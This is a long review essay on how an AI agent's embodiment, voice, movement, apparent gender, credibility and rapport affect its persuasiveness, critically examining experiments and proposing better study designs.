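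To test whether credibility explained the results, the researchers also asked participants to rate their agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise. Credibility can't explain why the unnamed woman outperformed the chatbot, because both averaged 4.69 out of 7. The whale scored highest, at 5.32, and a statistical model linked about a quarter of its advantage over the chatbot to credibility (0.125 of 0.506 products). The Thunberg likeness had the largest effect on choices, but the model linked almost none of it to credibility. Even for the whale, credibility may not have caused the choices, because participants gave their ratings after the conversation, and being persuaded may have led them to rate the whale more highly. They may also have understood "expertise" differently for a whale than for a woman.

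About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants returned and chose products again before having another conversation. The whale group chose an average of 0.66 more low-packaging products than the group with no agent (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 1.10). The other three figures had smaller advantages, from 0.26 to 0.45, which were not statistically significant. The chatbot again made no difference. The unnamed woman, who provides the best test of embodiment, had the smallest advantage of the four figures.

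This result doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. Participants could repeat their assigned session before the follow-up, and a software fault left usable records of the repeat session for only 142 people. Among those who returned for the follow-up, the whale group's average rose from 2.86 just after the first conversation to 3.24, while the average in the group with no agent rose only from 2.56 to 2.71. A fading effect would have lowered the whale group's score, so a second conversation probably contributed to the rise. Those who returned were also older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who dropped out, though the six groups lost similar shares of people.

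The whale's effect did not clearly last longer than that of the other figures either. Its lead over their average was 0.33 products, with an interval that just included zero (−0.01 to 0.66). One person who had talked with the whale reported thinking about refills at every purchase, but people who had met the Watson likeness and the unnamed woman gave similar accounts. The whale may have been more memorable, but the researchers did not measure what people remembered.

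### Studies that found little or no gain

In the 1990s, some designers expected a character in a program to make users happier and more productive, an idea known as the persona effect. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) conducted a meta-analysis of 25 studies comparing interfaces with and without a visible human-like face. Adding a face explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variance in results, equivalent to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation if the groups are of equal size. The effects were larger on questionnaires and interviews than on behavioural measures such as task performance and memory.

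The unnamed woman in the packaging experiment showed the opposite pattern: she changed people's choices without clearly changing their attitudes. This may be because agents that converse freely differ from the older characters. A choice between packages may also be unusually easy to influence minutes after a conversation about packaging.

Lim and colleagues found that giving an agent a body in virtual reality increased presence. Sixty people talked with a health coach run by GPT-4, first to get to know it and then about nutrition and exercise. Forty wore a headset and spoke with a figure seated in a virtual living room, while the other 20 typed to a coach with no body. The headset group scored 3.16 out of 5 for social presence, against 2.81 for the text group. The gap was much wider for the sense of being physically in the environment (3.57 against 2.35), but a headset would increase that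 even with no figure in the room.

Afterwards, Lim and colleagues offered everyone a snack, supposedly as thanks, and noted whether they took a healthy one. They analysed these choices only among the headset users, to see whether the coach's gender mattered, and found no reliable effect. They did not report whether headset users chose healthier snacks than typists, so the study shows a rise in presence but not whether snack choices changed with it. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn nevertheless cite it as evidence that embodiment did not reliably change snack choice.

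*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and an animated face more directly. It divided 92 adults into four groups of 23. In three groups, an LLM played the participant 30 years in the future. One group typed to this future self, another spoke with it and heard it reply in a clone of their own voice, and the third also saw an animated face. A control group talked with an agent that had a neutral voice and face.

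The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves, which other research has linked to better financial decisions and health. Compared with the control group, this feeling rose by 0.60 points with text, 0.76 with voice and 0.74 with the animated face. The three formats did not differ reliably in this effect or in how persuasive users rated them.

People in the text and voice groups also saw a still portrait of themselves, artificially aged. Comparing the voice and animated groups therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the moving face, and there was no detectable difference between them. Because all three groups saw a figure, the study can't show whether adding one to plain text helps. If the still images caused the gain in the packaging experiment, *Future You* would not have detected a similar effect.

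The study was also small, with 23 people in each group. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and would have missed a difference half that size about three times in four. The result rules out a very large advantage for the animated face, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a face. Ten psychology practitioners played distressed first-year students and tried both kinds. On average they rated the voice-only agents slightly higher for trust (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10) and for how well the conversation addressed their concerns (8.15 against 7.2). One practitioner valued a friendly face, but another found the face's negative expressions distressing, and a third liked being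 able to imagine a trusted person behind the voice.

The study had only ten participants, who were playing a role, so it can't show which version users in general would prefer. The two versions also ran on different platforms, and the ratings didn't measure persuasion. The comments do suggest that average effects may be small partly because the same face can help one user and put off another.

An agent with a voice but no body can persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an LLM shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, even when the LLM had not been told to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed beliefs more than conversations on unrelated topics did, both in text (32 people) and in audio (24 people). They did not compare audio with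 text, and the audio users could read a transcript, so the study can't show whether the voice added anything.

### Robots and on-screen agents

A robot has a physical presence as well as a figure and a voice. People generally comply more with a social robot than with a leaflet, a phone or an ordinary computer, but comparisons between robots and on-screen agents have had mixed results. The two often differ in size, looks and novelty as well as physical presence. Showing the same robot to one group in the room and to another over live video would remove most of these differences. In most experiments on persuasive robots, people met the robot only once, in a laboratory, so any advantage could shrink once people are used to having the robot at home.

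### How to separate the figure from the voice

The packaging experiment makes it reasonable to expect that a talking figure will influence an immediate, concrete choice more than a text chatbot does. To find out whether the figure or the speech is responsible, an experiment needs at least four groups:

| | Agent's words in writing | Agent's words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | Text chatbot | Voice agent |
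| Figure | Character with written replies | Talking character |

The effect of the figure is the average difference between the two rows, and the effect of the voice is the average difference between the two columns. The design also shows whether a figure helps more when it speaks. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared only the top left cell with the bottom right. All users should reply in the same way, for example by typing, or the measured effect of the agent's voice will include the effect of users speaking aloud. Testing spoken input too would double the number of groups to eight. The same LLM with the same instructions should supply the agent's words in every group.

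Even then, the conversations may differ. In *Future You*, careers and business made up 52.6 per cent of the messages in the text group, while reflections on life and the future were the most common theme in the voice and animated groups. If people talk differently to a face, the LLM will answer differently and may make different arguments.

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, distinguish two effects of a figure. A designer choosing an interface needs to know the total effect, which includes any change the figure causes in the conversation. The direct effect is the figure's effect when the words stay the same. Adjusting afterwards for how interesting people found the conversation won't isolate the direct effect, because the figure may have influenced their interest too, and the adjustment would undo the benefit of random assignment.

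Hamada and Gu built a tool for measuring the total effect. It adds a figure to a commercial voice AI without changing the AI's voice or how it generates replies, and the experimenter can show no figure, a still one or one whose mouth moves with the speech. They have not yet tested whether the figure changes anything. To measure the direct effect, they recommend playing the same recorded speech to everyone, although this means participants can't have a real conversation. A recording would also let researchers test whether the figure distracts people, since distraction should reduce the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.

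If the figure had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 800 people across its four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the figure's effects when it speaks and when it doesn't, the experiment would need about 3,100. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes or choices would reduce both numbers.

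## Appearance, voice and movement

A designer who gives an agent a figure and a voice still has to decide how it should look, sound and move. Researchers often run these decisions together as "human-likeness", but four properties can vary separately:

- Visual realism is how closely the figure resembles a filmed person.
- Voice quality is how closely the speech resembles a recording of a person.
- Realism of movement is how natural the figure's gestures, posture and facial movements look.
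- Consistency is how well the other properties match. A lifelike face with a robotic voice is inconsistent, while a cartoon robot with a robotic voice is not.

Consistency between face and voice matters only if matching combinations score higher on average than mismatched ones. Suppose people rate a cartoon with a synthetic voice at 3 out of 7, a lifelike face adds one point, and a human voice adds two. The lifelike face with the synthetic voice then scores 4, the cartoon with the human voice 5, and the lifelike face with the human voice 6. The matching and mismatched combinations both average 4.5, so people are responding to the face and the voice but not to the match between them.

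*Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion* (Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues, 2020) describes early evidence that consistency among an agent's features affects how people respond to it. Nass and Gong (1999) found that matching the realism of an agent's features improved people's impressions more than making each feature as realistic as possible. Gong and Lai (2001) found that people who heard a synthetic voice throughout did a task better than people who heard a mixture of synthetic and human speech, but those who heard the mixture liked the system more and thought they had done better.

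People also find it hard to judge one property of an agent independently of the others. In Parmar and colleagues' own experiment, participants rated the quality of an agent's movements 3.96 on average when it had a human voice and 3.17 when it had a synthetic one, although the movements were the same.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and liking gives way to unease. He expected liking to recover for a robot that nobody could tell from a person. This dip in liking is known as the uncanny valley. If it exists for virtual humans, and if unease makes people less willing to take advice, a nearly realistic health coach should persuade less than a cartoon one.

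*The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a systematic review, describes several explanations for the uncanny valley. One with strong support is perceptual mismatch, where people feel uneasy because some of an agent's features look more human than others. If this is right, a designer could avoid the effect with a consistent cartoon. Another explanation is that a very human-like figure raises expectations that its behaviour doesn't meet. A third concerns the agent's apparent mind. An agent that talked about its own feelings, such as being hungry, unsettled people more than one that recognised the user's hunger.

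The reviewers screened 21,897 records and kept 29 studies, with 4,153 users in total. They excluded studies in which people only looked at pictures or videos, because they wanted to know what happens when people interact with an agent directly. They judged the uncanny valley to be present in 8 studies and unclear in the other 21.

The 21 unclear results are not evidence against the uncanny valley, because many of these studies measured how appealing people found the agent but not how eerie. Only three of the 29 measured human-likeness, appeal and eeriness together. The eight positive results are only weak evidence for the valley, because the reviewers rated three of them weak in quality, five moderate and none strong.

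The criteria for a positive result are also a problem. To find a valley, researchers need at least four levels of human-likeness, so that they can see liking rise, fall and rise again. An experiment with two agents can only show which one people prefer. In one of the eight positive studies, Song and Shin (2022) found that a hyper-realistic celebrity seemed less uncanny than a cartoon version of the same celebrity. That result may reflect how people expect a familiar face to look more than a general dip in liking. Estimates of where the dip occurs also vary widely, with some research placing it at 70 to 90 per cent human-likeness and some finding another at 10 to 30 per cent.

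Even if the uncanny valley were well established, the review's evidence would only concern users' impressions of agents, because it did not cover persuasion. In one of its studies, Zheleva and colleagues (2023) found that users who thought an agent was uncanny kept making eye contact with it, which suggests that unease may not change people's behaviour much. The conversations in the review averaged 11 minutes, and no study followed users over time to see whether they got used to the agent.

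### Realistic and unrealistic faces

*Can a Virtual Cat Persuade You?* (Zanbaka, Goolkasian and Hodges, 2006) tested whether a speaker's visual realism affects persuasion. Participants heard a persuasive passage from a male or female speaker, who was a real person, a virtual human, or a virtual character that looked like an ogre or a cat. The virtual speakers changed attitudes as effectively as the real people, and visual realism made no detectable difference. Participants also rated the virtual speakers more favourably than the human ones. The experiment may have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that looking unrealistic does not make a speaker much less persuasive.

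*The doctor's digital double* (Dai and MacDorman, 2018) made a closer comparison between a filmed actor and a computer-animated double. In its online story, 738 students each played a patient with higher than normal blood sugar. A doctor explained what diabetes is and invited them for another test, and they chose one of four replies at each of seven points. Half the students saw the actor as the doctor, and half saw the double. Animators had modelled the double on photographs of the actor and set its movements by hand to follow the film. Both versions had the actor's recorded voice.

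People who saw the animated doctor had stronger intentions to follow the advice, and enjoyed the consultation more, than people who saw the actor. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that inconsistency is harmful, since the animated doctor combined an artificial face with a human voice.

The experiment doesn't show that eeriness is harmless, though, because participants rated the double as less realistic than the actor but no eerier. An earlier experiment that Dai and MacDorman cite provides better evidence. It used the same computer model in another story, and people found the double eerier and less attractive than the actor but were just as willing to follow the advice.

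Ratings of the doctor's eeriness depended more on what he said than on how he was drawn. In half the consultations he was encouraging, and in the other half he complained, discouraged the patient and made a joke at the patient's expense. The rude doctor was rated 0.26 points eerier on a scale from −1 to 1, while animation had almost no effect. Eeriness questionnaires therefore seem to measure ordinary dislike as well, which is another reason to be careful with studies that infer an uncanny valley from ratings.

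Visual realism changes impressions, but these experiments give no sign that lowering it makes attitudes or intentions harder to change. There is less evidence about choices, although the beluga whale in the packaging experiment influenced them about as much as the human figures did. A less realistic figure may even suit some users better. *When chatbots are perceived as "understanding"* cites research in which unrealistic agents seemed less threatening than realistic ones, particularly to people under stress.

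Attractiveness is distinct from realism, since even a cartoon can be good-looking. The 2025 review uses "attractiveness" for any favourable judgement, including that an agent is friendly or intelligent, so most of its findings under that heading aren't about looks. One exception is a study by Hao and colleagues (2024), in which participants preferred an agent with a supermodel's features to one with average features.

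Some evidence suggests that good looks affect persuasion as well as liking. *A New Uncanny Valley?* (Do, McMahan and Wisniewski, 2022) cites several studies in which a virtual human's attractiveness affected how persuasive it was. But the less attractive double of the actor was no less persuasive. The elaboration likelihood model offers one way to reconcile these results, because a patient who has just heard that they may have diabetes has a reason to weigh the arguments and ignore the doctor's looks, even in a fictional scenario.

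### Human and synthetic voices

Researchers have compared human and synthetic speech through several generations of technology and found much the same result each time, that people prefer the human voice but aren't persuaded more by it. Stern and colleagues found this in 1999 with the synthetic voices of the time, and Parmar and colleagues found it again in 2020. In the 2020 study, a human recording raised average trust in a health counsellor from 5.98 to 6.44 and the credibility of the information from 5.48 to 5.84, but didn't affect how far people changed their intentions.

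Do and colleagues tested whether a better synthetic voice would close the gap in impressions. One group heard the standard version of Amazon's "Joanna" voice, which joins together fragments of recorded speech. Another heard the neural version, which generates speech with a neural network and which people had found more natural and human-like in earlier research. A third group heard a woman's recorded voice. All 79 participants watched the same animated woman spend just over two minutes arguing that universities should make students sit comprehensive exams in their final year.

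| Voice | Trustworthiness, male listeners | Trustworthiness, female listeners | Trustworthiness, everyone | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 4.69 | 4.25 | 4.47 | 1.88 |
| Neural | 3.13 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 2.00 |
| Standard synthetic | 3.42 | 4.48 | 3.95 | 1.96 |

People trusted the speaker less with the neural voice than with the human one, and no more than with the standard synthetic voice, even though the neural voice used better technology. The difference came from the men, as women's ratings of the three voices did not differ reliably.

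Do and colleagues suggest that the neural voice fell into an uncanny valley because it was good enough for odd pauses and inflections to stand out. That explanation requires people to trust the neural voice less than both the standard synthetic voice and the human one. The averages fit this pattern, but the difference between the two synthetic voices was not significant. The pattern among men is also uncertain because only about 13 men heard each voice. The researchers ran 27 tests on people's impressions and found three significant results, when chance alone would produce one or two.

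The three attitude averages are nearly identical, but they aren't strong evidence that voice quality doesn't matter. People varied so much that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two voices only if it was at least about 2.8 points, and the whole speech moved people by only about 2. The study could have missed a voice that made the speech half as effective. The case that voice quality has little effect on attitudes rests instead on the agreement between several studies over more than twenty years.

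Synthetic voices have improved since then, and LLMs can now hold telephone conversations in lifelike voices. Partly for this reason, researchers have begun to compare artificial voices with each other as well as with human ones. Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* reports a field experiment in which a voice chatbot tried to persuade customers. No single voice was best. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. How old the voice sounded made no overall difference. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size of the city and whether it was a weekday. Some of these differences may be due to chance, so a company would do well to retest them before choosing a voice for each group.

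Researchers have been slower to test newer artificial faces. The figures in the packaging experiment were static images, and those in the virtual-reality experiment by Lim and colleagues followed users with their gaze but moved their lips only roughly in time with their speech. Neither experiment shows how people would respond to a moving, talking figure they could not distinguish from a person on a video call.

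### When movement gets in the way

The most surprising result on human-likeness concerns movement. Parmar and colleagues had 305 people in the United States talk online with a virtual counsellor about appointing a health care proxy, a person who makes medical decisions for someone too ill to make them. The conversation lasted about ten minutes, and users picked their replies from a menu. At the beginning and the end, the agent asked them to rate their willingness to appoint a proxy on a ten-point scale.

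The researchers developed the script with a physician and filmed a trained health counsellor performing it. They then made 12 versions of the agent by combining three kinds of movement with a human or synthetic voice and a realistic or cartoon-like finish. In some versions, only the agent's lips moved. In others, a program chose gestures and shifts of posture from a library, as is done for most such agents. For the rest, an animator copied the counsellor's movements from the film by hand.

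| Movement | Rated quality of movement | Satisfaction with the agent | Change in willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips only | 2.91 | 4.44 | +1.35 |
| Gestures from a library | 3.52 | 4.96 | −0.04 |
| Movements copied by hand | 4.18 | 5.08 | +0.41 |

The agent that participants liked least was the most persuasive. Across participants, change in willingness had almost no correlation with trust in the agent (.007) or with the credibility of the information (−.005). Voice and visual style made no difference to persuasion, but the test of visual style was weak because participants did not see the realistic version as more realistic than the cartoon one.

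Parmar and colleagues think the movement distracted people from information they needed. They point out that the hand-copied movements, which were the most natural and so perhaps the least distracting, did less damage than the library gestures. This argument is shaky because the two groups differed by only 0.45 points, while individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The researchers report the difference as significant, but it would not be significant in a simple comparison of the averages, given the number of people in the analysis.

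The statistics for persuasion imply that the analysis included about 233 of the 305 participants, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest. Participants also started with an average willingness of 7.35 out of 10, which left many of them little room to rise. If the group with the still agent happened to start lower, it had more room to rise than the others. The study measured participants' intentions about a decision that most of them probably had no need to make, so nobody knows whether more of them went on to appoint a proxy.

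Other studies suggest that natural movement can help. Guadagno and colleagues (2007), as reported by Do and colleagues, found that virtual humans were more influential when they behaved realistically. That experiment took place in virtual reality, where a motionless figure at close range may be more disconcerting than one in a browser window. Lane and colleagues (2013) found that people learning intercultural skills took longer to respond to animated characters than to still ones. The researchers took this as a sign of deeper engagement, but distraction would also slow people down.

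Realistic movement reliably improves impressions, but its effect on attitudes and intentions seems to depend on the setting. Parmar and colleagues suggest that an agent might move normally for most of a conversation and keep still at the moments that matter most. The idea is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it, because each agent behaved the same way throughout. There is also little support in their results for matching an agent's properties to each other. The properties mostly acted independently, so a designer could improve the voice without worrying much about whether it matched the face.

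### Similarity and gender

People tend to like others who resemble them and to take more notice of what they say, so an agent might persuade better if it shares the user's gender, background or accent. Kantharaju and colleagues cite supporting work by Bailenson and colleagues (2008), in which people were more influenced by agents that looked like them.

The evidence on culture and ethnicity is less clear. In *The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents*, Yin, Bickmore and Cortés built two agents that spoke English and Spanish, one designed to seem Anglo-American and the other Latino, and tested them with people from both groups. The effect of matching the agent to the user's culture depended on the user's personality. In a study by Hale and Hamilton (2016), included in the 2025 review, people did not find agents of their own ethnicity more appealing.

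Some early studies of gender found the reverse of what similarity predicts. In the experiment by Zanbaka and colleagues, female speakers were more persuasive to men, and male speakers were more persuasive to women. Kantharaju and colleagues describe a similar result from Siegel and colleagues (2009), who gave the same robot a male or a female voice and had it ask for donations. Men gave more often to the robot with the female voice, while women had no preference.

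Zanbaka and colleagues suggest that the cross-gender pattern occurs because people apply some of their gender stereotypes about other people to virtual characters. Attraction is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the evidence, since the study found the pattern with every kind of speaker, including characters that looked like an ogre or a cat.

Other studies, both cited by Lim and colleagues, found that matching the agent's gender to the user's helps. In a 2007 experiment by Guadagno and colleagues, a virtual human changed participants' attitudes to a campus security policy more when it shared their gender. Ghazali and colleagues (2018) found that a robot of the user's own gender provoked less reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose.

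In their own experiment, Lim and colleagues gave the 40 people who wore headsets a health coach of the same gender or the other one. They expected matching to make the coach more likeable and a healthy snack more popular here too, but it did neither. Women liked their coach more than men did, whatever its gender. The published estimates imply that 14 of the 18 people with a coach of the other gender chose a healthy snack, against 9 of the 19 with a coach of their own. This favours cross-gender coaches, but with such small groups the difference could easily be chance.

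The clearest effect was on how long people looked at the coach. Men looked at a female coach for about 72 per cent of the conversation and at a male coach for about 49 per cent. Women looked slightly more at a male coach than at a female one, but the difference was not reliable. The study was too small to show whether people who looked at a coach for longer also took more of its advice.

A far larger experiment suggests that gender has little effect on average. In Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, 4,300 people each had a telephone conversation with an AI agent that tried to change their view on a political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same instructions and randomly assigned it a male or a female voice, so only the voice differed by design. The effect of voice is hard to isolate in human conversation because men and women often argue differently as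 well as sounding different.

Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. However, only the female voice became less persuasive when it argued for a position that went against gender stereotypes. As a hypothetical example, if people expect women to favour spending on childcare over weapons, a female voice would be at a disadvantage when arguing for weapons spending. An average across topics can hide such an effect because a penalty on some topics changes the average only slightly.

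The listeners may have been reacting to more than the sound. A voice, like a visible figure, can change how people talk to the agent, and so how the LLM replies. The experiment therefore can't show whether listeners discount an argument because they hear it in a woman's voice.

Jia also found that the gender of a sales voice mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Together with the telephone experiment, this suggests that people respond to whether a voice suits the message and the way it is delivered, rather than to its gender alone. The small early studies each used only one or a few topics, which may partly explain why they disagree.

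### Gaze, gesture and emotional expression

An agent's nonverbal behaviour includes its gaze, hand gestures and facial expressions. Most studies of these measure only what people thought of the agent.

Gaze is hard to study alone because designers usually change other behaviour with it. The 2025 review describes an extroverted agent that looked at the user 90 per cent of the time and an introverted one that did so 30 per cent. Users found the introverted agent more unsettling, but it also dropped its shoulders and expressed more sadness and fear, so gaze may have had little to do with their reaction.

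Responding to the user's gaze may matter more than the amount of eye contact. When virtual interviewers conducted a survey (Conrad et al., 2015), people enjoyed the interview more if the agent waited for them to look at it, paused when they looked away and offered help when they needed it. People were nearly twice as likely to respond with a "yes" or an "aha" to an agent whose face moved more, but they felt less comfortable with it and thought it less natural.

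Few studies have tested gesture directly. In the film experiment by Kantharaju and colleagues, authoritative agents pointed a finger or made a ring with finger and thumb, while friendly ones moved an open hand in time with their speech. The agents also differed in age, clothes and wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the gestures. In the proxy experiment, the versions differed mainly in gesture, along with shifts of posture, and the agents that made these movements persuaded less.

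Smiling makes an agent seem warmer, but not necessarily more credible. Creed and Beale (2012) found that people thought an agent with happy, warm and empathic expressions was more likeable and caring than one with none, but no more trustworthy or intelligent. In a study by Luo and colleagues (2023), about 60 per cent of users thought agents with positive expressions looked friendliest. Some of the others complained of a "fake smile", and a few found a disgusted agent more professional.

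The right expression also depends on the situation. Prendinger and colleagues (2006) had people play a game that the agent was bound to lose, and found that players were more stressed when the agent expressed joy than when it expressed sadness. A virtual coach that smiles when a user admits to missing a week of exercise could have a similar effect.

An agent's facial expressions can change what people do without changing how they rate the agent. Wang and colleagues (2021) compared an agent with a blank face, one that copied the user's expressions and one that adapted its expressions to the user's emotions. People rated the three alike but spent more time with the adaptive one. The extra time might give an agent more chance to persuade, but the study didn't test that.

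Researchers have begun to connect emotional expression to persuasion more directly. In *Designing empathic virtual agents*, Parmar, Olafsson and colleagues (2022) added simulated empathy to the features the group had already tested with its health counsellor. The 2025 review cites their work as evidence that empathy makes an agent more appealing, but warns that signs of emotion can also make an agent more uncanny. Work published in 2026 examines emotional expression in four-legged virtual agents. This is useful for theory because an animal character can express emotion without looking human, so human-likeness can't explain any effect its expressions have on persuasion.

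### Copying the user's movements

People in conversation often copy each other's posture and gestures without noticing, and many psychologists believe this helps them get along. A virtual human can copy a user far more precisely than a person could. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had students in virtual reality listen to an agent argue that they should carry identity cards on campus at all times. The agent repeated the student's own head movements four seconds later for half of the students, and used head movements recorded from another participant for the rest.

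The students agreed more with the agent that copied their head movements and rated it more favourably, though they generally could not tell that it was copying them. Both agents moved their heads like a real person and differed only in whether those movements followed the listener's, so neither realism nor the amount of movement can explain the result.

Later studies of mimicry have given mixed results. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, a systematic review, lists an experiment by Hasler and colleagues in which mimicry increased empathy with virtual members of another social group, though the reviewers had doubts about its risk of bias. Hale and Hamilton had an agent copy people's head and torso movements after one to three seconds, and people found it no more appealing than an agent that didn't copy them.

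Hale and Hamilton did not measure attitude change, so their results don't directly contradict the finding that mimicry persuades. They do cast doubt on the usual explanation, that people agree with an agent that copies them because they like it more. The difference in delay is one possible reason for the conflict, since people may be more likely to notice mimicry delayed by one second than by four. Users who notice an agent copying them could easily think it is mocking them.

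## Credibility and rapport

An agent that looks pleasant and moves naturally may still strike users as ignorant or cold. Credibility is the user's judgement that a source is trustworthy and knows the subject. Rapport is a felt connection between user and agent. An agent can have one without the other, but designers try to build both because people tend to take advice from speakers they believe and like.

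### What credibility and rapport consist of

A speaker's credibility has two parts: trustworthiness, which means being honest, and expertise, which means being in a position to know. A speaker can have one without the other, like a car dealer who keeps quiet about a car's known faults, or an honest friend who knows nothing about cars. In 1990 the marketing researcher Roobina Ohanian added attractiveness as a third part in her scale for rating the credibility of celebrities in advertisements. People rate the celebrity on five pairs of opposites for each part, such as "dependable / undependable" and "expert / not an expert". An agent's total score can therefore rise just because it has become better looking, which has little to do with whether its claims are true.

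*Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)* (Lim, 2025) uses a theory from the psychologists Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal, who described three signs of rapport between people: they pay attention to each other, they are friendly and caring, and they coordinate their behaviour. In this theory, friendliness matters most when people have just met, coordination matters most later, and attention matters throughout.

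A virtual cardiologist that gives accurate advice about exercise and cites the evidence, but never asks how the user is, has credibility but little rapport. Users may enjoy the company of an agent that remembers their bad knee and asks after their grandchildren, but still check its advice elsewhere if it is vague about how much exercise they need.

People's impressions of a speaker's kindness and knowledge affect each other. Dai and MacDorman varied both in their online story. They made the doctor encouraging or rude, and to vary his apparent knowledge, they had a nurse announce at the end either that he had won a fellowship or that a patient was suing him for malpractice. On a scale from −1 to 1, the kind doctor scored 0.38 points higher for competence than the rude one, while the fellowship raised his competence score by only 0.11 compared with the lawsuit. People also hardly distinguished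 his honesty from his goodwill, so the researchers merged the two into one measure of warmth.

The doctor's manner also affected how far people intended to follow his advice much more than the news about him did (0.45 points against 0.07). This doesn't show that warmth matters more than competence in general. About 40 per cent of what the doctor said conveyed his manner, while the news came in a short subplot. The rude doctor also insulted his patients, so part of the difference may come from the harm done by rudeness rather than the benefit of warmth. And some of the kind doctor's lines contained information that gave the patient a reason to come back for another test, such as that diabetes is common and that doctors know how to treat it.

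### Signalling an expert or a peer

An expert agent presents itself as having professional knowledge, and a peer agent as somebody like the user. Designers convey both roles through appearance and speech. A lab coat, grey hair, technical vocabulary and a reference to a medical journal suggest an expert. Everyday clothes, the user's own age, plain words and a story about struggling to exercise suggest a peer. Expertise should mainly increase an agent's credibility, and similarity to the user should mainly increase rapport, though a peer may also seem trustworthy because it has nothing to sell.

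Many agents combine several of these cues, as the authoritative and friendly agents in the film experiment did. Zalake, Woodward and colleagues varied only dress. They showed 12 adults a video of a virtual human in either professional clothes, such as a lab coat, or general clothes, such as a button-down shirt. With so few people, the experiment could detect only a very large effect on trust.

In *Embodied Conversational Agent Appearance for Health Assessment of Older Adults* (ter Stal, Broekhuis and colleagues, 2020), 20 people with an average age of 72 answered health questions from two virtual agents, a young woman called Sylvia and an older man called Egbert. Both agents were peers without medical expertise, so the study tested age and gender, not professional status. Participants rated Egbert as more authoritative, but this was the only reliable difference in 16 comparisons, and both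 agents had a median authority score of 2 out of 7. Participants were no more likely to say they would follow Egbert's advice, with a median of 5 for him and 6 for Sylvia, a difference that could be chance.

The participants' comments show why such cues are hard to control. Egbert's beard and glasses made some people think of a scientist. Others thought he looked old and therefore unhealthy, a drawback for a health coach. One participant disliked him because he resembled an uncle with a similar name.

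A cue may also work only when it suits the topic. Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing appreciation and persuasion of embodied conversational agents for health behavior change*, tested three agents with three health topics among 732 older adults. People rated an agent as more persuasive, and were more willing to use it, when its appearance matched the topic, but they did not rate its personality more highly. This suggests that people judged whether the agent was right for the job rather than whether it was pleasant. However, the study measured perceived persuasiveness, not whether participants changed.

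An agent's arguments can matter more than its appearance, even when the aim is to make it seem familiar. In *Argumentation is More Important than Appearance for Designing Culturally Tailored Virtual Agents*, Murali, Shamekhi and colleagues (2020) separately adapted an exercise coach's appearance and arguments to Indian or American culture. Indian participants were more satisfied with the coach when its arguments suited their culture, regardless of its appearance.

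Citing an expert can raise the perceived quality of a message without making people expect to act on it, as citing a nutritionist did in the healthy-eating study by Thomas and colleagues. Calling the agent itself an expert may also add little. Boissin and colleagues found that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Some participants may have thought of the AI as an expert too, so the two labels may have given similar credibility. Or the evidence may have been specific enough for people to judge it without relying on the source.

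### Why ratings can't show that credibility persuades

In many studies, the people who find an agent most credible also find it most persuasive. It is tempting to conclude that credibility persuades, but the same people usually give both ratings on the same questionnaire after the conversation. There are at least three other explanations:

- Being persuaded may raise the rating, as may have happened with the whale in the packaging experiment.
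- Earlier opinions may affect both ratings. A keen walker will probably find a walking coach both sensible and convincing.
- Some people give high scores to everything.

In Dai and MacDorman's study, ratings of the doctor's warmth, competence and eeriness together accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in intentions to follow his advice among the 222 participants who rated the doctor himself. The randomly assigned differences (his manner, the news about him, and whether he was filmed or animated) accounted for only about 29 per cent in the full sample. Much of the link therefore seems to come from differences between people who met the same doctor. Finding him credible may have led some of them to plan to follow his advice, but others may have found him credible because they already accepted it.

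Statistical models that trace a path from one rating to another have the same weakness. In an experiment by Vonschallen and colleagues, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a GPT-4 agent, then could reallocate resources as it recommended. Giving the agent information about the user or the topic made it more persuasive. In their model, this happened mainly because people thought better of the agent and then of its message. But the experiment randomly assigned only the information, not people's opinions of the agent, so better arguments could have changed the decisions directly and improved those opinions as a side effect. Instructing the agent to be assertive and outgoing had no significant effect, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

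To show that credibility persuades, an experimenter has to change it without changing the argument. The experimenter could tell one group that an agent's advice comes from a hospital's heart specialists and another that it comes from volunteers at a walking club, then have the agent say the same words to both. Attitudes would be measured before and after in both groups, and in a third group that meets no agent. A separate sample should rate the agent's credibility to check that the introductions change it, because asking the main participants for ratings before the agent speaks could make them unusually alert to its credentials.

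A single cue could still change attitudes in some way other than by raising credibility. The word "hospital", for example, might remind people of illness and frighten them into walking. The case for credibility would be stronger if several unrelated cues, such as a qualification, a record of accurate advice and the lack of anything to sell, all raised credibility and changed attitudes. Varying the strength of the arguments as well would show whether credibility makes people accept weak arguments or pay closer attention to strong ones.

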